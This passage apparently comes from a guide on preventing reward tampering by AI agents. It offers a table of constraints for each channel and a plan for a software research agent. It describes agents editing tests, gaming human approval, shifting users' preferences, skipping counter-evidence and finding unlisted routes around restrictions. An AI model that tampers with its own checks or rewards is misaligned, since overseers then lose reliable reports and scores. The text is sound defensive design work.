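These restrictions do not require modeling the agent's beliefs or changing its objective, but they can block useful work. For example, a coding agent that cannot edit tests cannot fix a faulty one, although it can propose a change for a person to review. The developer cannot remove access when the system's job is to influence the channel, as when it writes notes or recommends articles.

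A restriction covers only the routes the developer has found. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. A restriction is still worth combining with a better objective, because it makes tampering harder and the objective reduces what the agent gains if the restriction fails.

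### Choosing a constraint for each channel

| Channel | Constraint to try first | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or sensor encoder | Train it without the task, then freeze it | It may keep the wrong details | The developer tells it to ignore something important |
| Crops and search queries | Reward evidence that supports a known correct answer | Questions with answer keys | The system does not search well when nobody knows the answer |
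| Notes and summaries | Train the summariser separately and keep a log it cannot edit | Storage and extra computation | The agent never reopens the log |
| Tests and reward sensors | Remove write access and score a separate run | The agent cannot repair faulty tests itself | The agent finds a route that nobody listed |
| Human approval | Ask about actions chosen independently of those taken | Supervisors' time | Tampering raises only its own score |
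| Users' preferences | Use a path-specific objective and a hold-out group | A simulator, and possibly lower engagement | Ordinary recommendations still change preferences |

### A plan for a research agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to find out whether proposed changes would make its software faster. The agent searches documents, keeps notes, edits a copy of the program and runs tests. The developer could combine the constraints as follows.

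1. **Set the access rights.** Let the agent edit its notes and its copy of the program, but give it read-only search. Save every search result and test output in a log that it cannot change. Run the final tests on another machine, using the original test files and a separate timer.

2. **Make the correct result worth more than the search.** Train on past proposals whose effects the company has already measured. Give 1 point for a correct conclusion, plus a bonus of

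   0.2 × (P(correct | all evidence) − P(correct | no evidence))

A frozen copy of the model should estimate both probabilities, so that training cannot raise the bonus by changing the model's confidence. The bonus always lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so a correct conclusion earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2. A search for counter-evidence that finds nothing should leave the bonus roughly unchanged, because the formula does not average over searches.

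3. **Train the notes separately.** Reward the summariser for keeping useful facts and for staying close to what it has read. Let the agent reopen the original log, and include training tasks that depend on a detail the summary is likely to omit.

4. **Test each channel before release.** Replace some search results to see whether the conclusion changes. Offer the agent a report that might contradict its plan and record whether it opens the report. Compare its notes with the log, and audit randomly chosen successes. If the agent ignores search results, add questions that it cannot answer without them. If it reads counter-evidence but rarely looks for it, add worked examples in which looking changes the conclusion.

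5. **Keep tampering detectors out of the reward.** Use their warnings to choose extra runs to audit and to decide whether to release the agent. If a detector finds a new way to tamper, close that route and train again from a version of the model that had not learned it.

6. **Watch for the agent's own work in its search results.** Once employees save its reports in the company's document library, a later search may return an old conclusion as if it were independent evidence. The developer can label these reports and exclude them from search by default. When the agent does need one, it should retrieve the original measurements along with the report.
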